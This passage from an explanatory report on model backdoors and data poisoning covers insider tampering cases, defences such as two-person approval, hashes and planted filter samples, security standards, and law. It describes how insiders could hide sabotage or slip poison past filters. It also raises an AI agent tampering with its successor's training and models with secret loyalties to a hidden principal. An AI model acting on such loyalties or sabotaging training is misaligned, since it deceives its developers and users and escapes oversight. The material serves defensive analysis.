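| After the customer's fine-tuning | Pruned | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The results varied widely between runs, but the clean reference gave a lower average in every comparison. Repairing the model after fine-tuning also worked better than repairing it before. The insurer should therefore repair and test the finished classifier, then repeat the test after the next monthly update.

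The buyer can also run the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs and investigate unexpected differences. If it uses a detector based on changed parameters, it should set the normal range with its own recent inputs and measure false alarms on a separate batch. The insurer would use real claim letters for this instead of a general collection of conversations.

Without a trusted base, the buyer has to rely more on tests of behaviour and limits on what the model can do. The buyer can vary features that should not affect the answer, such as the length of a letter, the language, the customer's location or the date, and look for sudden changes. The buyer can also plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and try to remove it. If the cleaning method fails, it is too weak, though success would not prove that it had removed an unknown backdoor.

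No set of tests can cover every possible trigger, and the 2022 undetectability theorems rule out any efficient test for some kinds of model. A buyer without a trusted base should therefore give the model only the data and tools it needs, and have a person approve actions that would be hard to reverse. The insurer could let such a model draft replies to claimants but give it no way to make payments or change bank details.

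## Organisational controls on staff who train models, 2024–2026

Staff at AI companies have misused their access several times since 2024, but none of the publicly known cases involved a backdoor in a model. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, disrupted a colleague's training runs, and somebody changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok without permission. Companies can make such acts harder by limiting what one person can change and recording who changed what. Most published security standards for AI developers are designed to prevent model theft and offer less protection against staff who tamper with models. The controls are weakest against executives, who can often override them.

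### What insiders are known to have done

ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern in its commercialisation technology team, in August 2024. The company said he had been "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, but also said rumours had exaggerated the damage. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) called an unusual sum to demand from an intern.

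A court of first instance found that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to Yang's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026) and UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. ByteDance has appealed, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The appeal was still undecided on 15 October 2026, when Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) appeared.

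Tian admits that he stopped or froze another intern's programs, so the dispute is about how far the interference went. The table compares his account with ByteDance's claims, as summarised in TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), and with a statement by five named witnesses, as described in Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026).

| | Tian | ByteDance | Five witnesses |
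|---|---|---|---|
| When | About ten days, around five times | June and July 2024 | March to late July 2024 |
| What he did | Used a program to stop or freeze one intern's jobs | Tampered with code in one research project | Altered the weights of a supporting model, the optimiser and the data order in two projects |
| Motive | The other intern was stopping colleagues' jobs | Discontent over how the team shared its resources | They dispute his explanation |

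Some of the alleged changes would have been hard to notice. The witnesses say, for example, that Tian doubled the size of the training steps while the logs kept showing normal values. They also say he made the order of the data depend on the clock, so that nobody could repeat a failed run to find the cause. ifeng looked into three of the witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects. This supports their claim to have been involved but doesn't confirm the technical details. Huxiu calls the statement one-sided, and Tian had not yet answered it publicly.

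The witnesses also accuse Tian of leaving an ordinary software back door on a shared drive, through which he could send commands. Nobody claims that he trained a model to respond to a trigger, and most of the alleged changes would have made training fail or produce a worse model.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to direct its answers on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* notes that xAI's statement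 strongly suggested an insider without quite saying so.

xAI had already blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* recalls. After the second incident it promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. In July, members of Congress asked which checks it had actually introduced, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Senator Hickenlooper's office published.

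The change to xAI's system prompt left the model's parameters as they were, so it was not a backdoor. The new behaviour appeared without a special trigger, and xAI removed it by restoring the old prompt.

In a less well-known case from September 2024, an engineer at a Beijing company logged in to a group of servers his department no longer used and deleted another department's files. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that nobody noticed for 17 hours, by which time the company had lost 89 terabytes of training material and models. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space for an acquaintance's model. He received a prison sentence of five years and ten months in March 2026, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

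These incidents show that people with legitimate access do misuse it, sometimes for petty reasons. They provide very little evidence of how common backdoors are. Training runs failed, a chatbot produced nonsense and files disappeared, whereas an insider who planted a working backdoor would try to leave no visible sign of it.

### Who has a reason to tamper

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the attackers most likely to tamper with an advanced AI system. States have the money, the motive and a history of sabotaging weapons programmes and industrial equipment, although they risk retaliation if the victim identifies them. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, but think terrorist groups are less likely to succeed because they would probably have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. Insiders face prosecution, but they already have access and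 know where the monitoring is weak.

The fourth kind of attacker on Banerjee and Aarne's list is an AI agent whose goals have diverged from its developer's. Such an agent might tamper with its successor's training if the company lets it do research. They think current models probably lack the ability to do this, and they give no likelihood for this case. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or stealing the weights.

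This ranking is a judgement and isn't based on estimates. The two groups it separates also overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, because a state may find it easiest to recruit someone who already works at the company. The known cases involved grievances and convenience, with no sign of a foreign government, but a professional operation would be less likely to be discovered.

Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider to target the privately sourced data used in fine-tuning and rating, which they suspect developers vet less strictly than web pages. They want developers to examine the portion that comes from outside suppliers more closely. A supplier could, for instance, record everyone who handled the data. This would help an investigator, but the developer would still have to trust the supplier to keep the record honestly.

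### Limiting what one person can change

Banerjee and Aarne start with controls on who can modify a dataset. Security engineers usually follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their work requires. At the insurer, a labeller could only enter classes for assigned photographs. A training engineer could read the approved dataset but not edit it, and the person who approved releases could not edit the model.

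The Beijing company broke the rule of least privilege in two ways. The engineer's old account still worked four weeks after the last notice telling staff to move their data, and it had administrator rights over another department's files. Closing the account or narrowing its rights would have prevented the deletion. Least privilege also limits what an outsider can do with a stolen login, but it does not stop data engineers from poisoning data they must edit for their job.

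Banerjee and Aarne recommend two-person approval for changes to datasets and data filters and for the release of a model. One person proposes a change, another examines it, and the system carries it out only once both have approved it. A single insider then needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer to get a malicious change through. xAI had a review process for prompts and someone bypassed it, so the system itself has to enforce the rule.

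What the reviewer looks at makes a large difference. Suppose a data engineer changes 500 of the insurer's 50,000 labels to "write-off". A reviewer who opens 50 photographs chosen at random from the whole set has about a 40% chance of seeing even one of them:

- 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the system shows the reviewer only the labels that changed since the last version, every photograph on the list is mislabelled, and opening two or three should be enough to raise questions. This works for small edits to data that has already been approved. A new batch of 50,000 photographs has no earlier version to compare it with, and a clean-label attack would contain no false labels to find.

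### Making changes visible

Write-once storage lets a program save and read a file, but not alter or delete it. Anyone who wants to correct the data has to save a new version beside the old one. The insurer could move each month's labels into such storage as soon as the labellers finish, so that neither a data engineer nor an administrator could quietly edit them later. However, the storage would also preserve any labels that were false from the start.

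A company can use hashes to check that a dataset has not changed, even if its storage allows editing. It would compute a hash of the approved dataset, keep the hash where the data team cannot reach it, and recompute it before training. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest keeping copies of the data in separate places and checking them the same way. To go undetected, an insider would then have to alter every copy as well as the recorded hash.

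Banerjee and Aarne also recommend checking the hashes of models in use, to catch a model swap. Ideally the check would run through a hardware-enforced channel, because an administrator who swapped the model might otherwise make the server report the old hash. Hashes do not help during training, because the parameters change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more research on training runs that an auditor can replay.

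A transformation log records every filter, correction and deletion applied to the data, and who was responsible for each. It can expose an attack that leaves no false label in the finished dataset. For example, an insurer's data engineer who wants the model to associate a sticker with write-offs could delete all the photographs that show the sticker on lightly damaged cars, claiming they are blurred, and keep the ones that show it on wrecks. The final dataset would look normal, but the log would list the rejected photographs, and an investigator could open them and see that they are sharp.

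Somebody has to review the log of staff actions, and the staff it covers must not be able to edit it. The log is mainly useful after someone discovers a backdoor, when investigators need to find out which step introduced the poisoned data and which models trained on it. It may also deter employees who know it exists.

### Keeping the filters secret and testing them

Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the work into compartments to make it harder for insiders to write poison that passes the data filters. The team that builds the spam filter, for example, would not know how another team looks for hidden messages. If a company uses three filters, each of which independently misses 10% of poisoned examples, 0.1% of the poison gets past all three. An insider who knows how to evade one filter gets 1% through, and someone who knows how to evade all three can get everything through.

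Real filters are not independent, so compartments would help less. The filters also do nothing against an insider who can add data after filtering.

An insider might tamper with a filter instead of evading it, by replacing it with a worse one or corrupting its training data. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting malicious samples that a sound filter should catch. If a filter normally catches 95 of 100 such samples and one month catches only 70, somebody may have weakened it. The company has to keep the samples secret from the people who run the filter, and remove any missed samples before training.

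Planted samples work like the known photographs that a company uses to check its labellers. They reveal a general fall in quality, but they don't reveal that someone has altered a filter to ignore a particular trigger unless some of the samples contain that trigger.

For attacks that get past all these measures, Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring models in use and restricting what they can do.

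### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this keeps companies from adopting them. Compartments may also lead engineers to build worse filters because they cannot see each other's work. The few people who know the whole system gain power over it, and any of them would be able to do great damage as a malicious insider.

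The most demanding proposal is a complete record of training. At each step, the developer might save the parameters before and after, the gradients, the optimiser state, the settings, the random seed and the batch of data. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving one copy of the parameters alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 1,400 terabytes, nearly eight times the size of Ant Group's copy of Hugging Face. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into a less demanding method. One compromise is to use occasional checkpoints, as Choi and colleagues do, although their tests can miss small changes.

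Banerjee and Aarne give no figures for the delays or the extra staff, so a company cannot weigh them against the risk. The burden is also likely to vary widely. The insurer retrains one small classifier a month and could probably introduce write-once storage, hashes and a second signature easily. In a laboratory where hundreds of engineers change data and code every day, each additional approval would noticeably slow the work.

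They say little about staff. They advise developers to strengthen their insider threat programmes but hardly discuss what these should include, such as background checks, a safe way to report a colleague, or prompt removal of access when somebody leaves or changes jobs.

Banerjee and Aarne's most useful suggestion for finding out which controls work is a series of government-led exercises. Intelligence staff would try to break into a developer's systems, and machine-learning specialists would separately try to poison a model, starting from various levels of access. In the first rounds, the specialists would have full access, full knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. The organisers would then remove these advantages one by one to find the weakest set of controls that still stops the attack. The exercises would use copies of the training systems, because a mistake in a real run could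 cost millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that using copies makes the exercises less realistic.

### Standards written mainly against theft

The best-known security standard for AI developers comes from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels based on the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. It recommends insider threat programmes and a sharp reduction in the number of people who can access the weights. But the report covers theft, and someone who isn't allowed to copy a model may still be able to change its training data. Banerjee and Aarne want to add protection against tampering to the top three levels.

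| Level | Attackers | Resources of a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced people, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by capable states, including many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

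Budget is an awkward measure of the threat an insider poses. A disgruntled training engineer doesn't need a million dollars, because the employer has already provided the access and the computers. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence agency belongs in level 4 or 5, but may take exactly the same actions as the disgruntled engineer in level 3. A company at level 3 could therefore rely on its protections only if the insider were acting alone.

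Developers' policies have also concentrated on theft. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well the company should protect the weights of its more dangerous models from leaking. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required protection against many kinds of thieves but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control, who are the insiders best placed to plant a backdoor. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

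RAND has also examined how to make developers follow a standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and set out four options for AI:

| Option | Main way of checking or helping | Expected security |
|---|---|---|
| Law that binds developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections, government break-in tests, protection for whistleblowers | High |
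| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Regular audits by an outside assessor | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside audit and a public register | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Shared intelligence, access to government vetting of personnel | Low |

Mitch and colleagues made the ratings, and they expect the first option to burden companies most. Two of the measures are directly relevant to insiders. Government vetting could uncover foreign ties that an employer cannot find. Whistleblower protection, which their comparison lists only under the first option, matters most when the person tampering with a model is the whistleblower's boss.

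### Executives and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne say that chief executives and technical chiefs need particular scrutiny as insiders. They can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to check them. Two-person approval offers little protection if one approver can dismiss the other. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as evidence of what senior people may do when nobody holds them to account.

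Those frauds also point to a limit on executive power. Volkswagen's managers relied on engineers to write the deceptive engine software, and a chief executive who wanted to corrupt a model would normally have to do the same. Each engineer could refuse, or could report the request if there is someone outside the chain of command to report it to. The limit weakens if an executive can give the task to an AI agent that writes code and starts training runs. Banerjee and Aarne also warn about junior engineers, who work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than an executive.

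An executive might want a model with a secret loyalty rather than one that misbehaves when it reads a password. Such a model would look for chances to serve its principal, the person or organisation that benefits, and choose how to do so. It could slant its political advice in one conversation and insert a security flaw into a program in another. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term threat, because there may be no fixed trigger or single planted action to look for.

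*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper published by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls on researchers to prioritise the problem. It argues that customers, journalists and regulators can object to a loyalty that a company declares but not to one designed to stay hidden, so finding hidden loyalties requires technical methods. It adds that simple secret loyalties already exist in open-weight models.

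The paper also cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This matches the behaviour of Grok 4, which users saw searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had looked for its owner's views because it could identify xAI as its maker. Users could see the searches and, if xAI is right, nobody planted the behaviour, so the case is at most a hint of what a secret loyalty might look like.

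Its most practical argument is that a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, so defenders can start by testing likely ones. If the insurer feared that its letter-answering model secretly favoured a repair firm, it could list the 30 firms it works with, put each name into the same letters and compare the replies. This test would not work for a vague tendency to behave badly, and it would miss a loyalty that appears only under conditions that the letters do not contain. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected such a narrow loyalty.

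It is doubtful that anyone could build the more ambitious version today. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the necessary intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation, though they expect this to change soon. They are also unsure whether poisoned web pages could teach something so precise. The effects of training may spread further than the attacker wants, as when a model fine-tuned on old bird names took on a 19th-century persona. A model that favoured its principal in every conversation would soon attract attention, and later training could weaken the loyalty.

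The case for working on secret loyalties now depends on how quickly models improve and how long defences take to develop, and nobody can predict either well. Organisational measures such as hashes, logs and second signatures are easier to justify because they help protect against a disgruntled engineer who plants a simple backdoor, whether or not secret loyalties ever become practical.

### What the law requires

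NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, describes poisoning and the known defences against it but is not binding. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to also write a voluntary standard, with requirements for access, approvals and insider monitoring. The standard would also let users verify which model and system prompt they are using, so they could notice an unannounced change like the one to Grok.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. An employee with a valid login may not count as an unauthorised third party, but the duty to deal with poisoned data has no exception for poisoning by staff.

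The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The insurer's classifier probably falls outside both groups, since the Act's entry on insurance covers the pricing of life and health policies, not damaged cars.

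The criminal law on staff who poison a model is unsettled, at least in the United States. Banerjee and Aarne say that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has applied it to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

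In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use it. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), however, a federal appeals court upheld an IT manager's conviction under the same Act for deliberately damaging his employer's systems, even though his job gave him access to them. A prosecutor might argue that poisoning a model is damage of the same kind.

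*Van Buren* gives companies a legal reason to set access limits precisely. If an insurer's training engineer can alter a dataset only by breaking into it, doing so plainly exceeds any authorisation. If the engineer's account can edit everything, the insurer may have to prove that the engineer intended to do damage, which is difficult when a few hundred false labels can look like carelessness.
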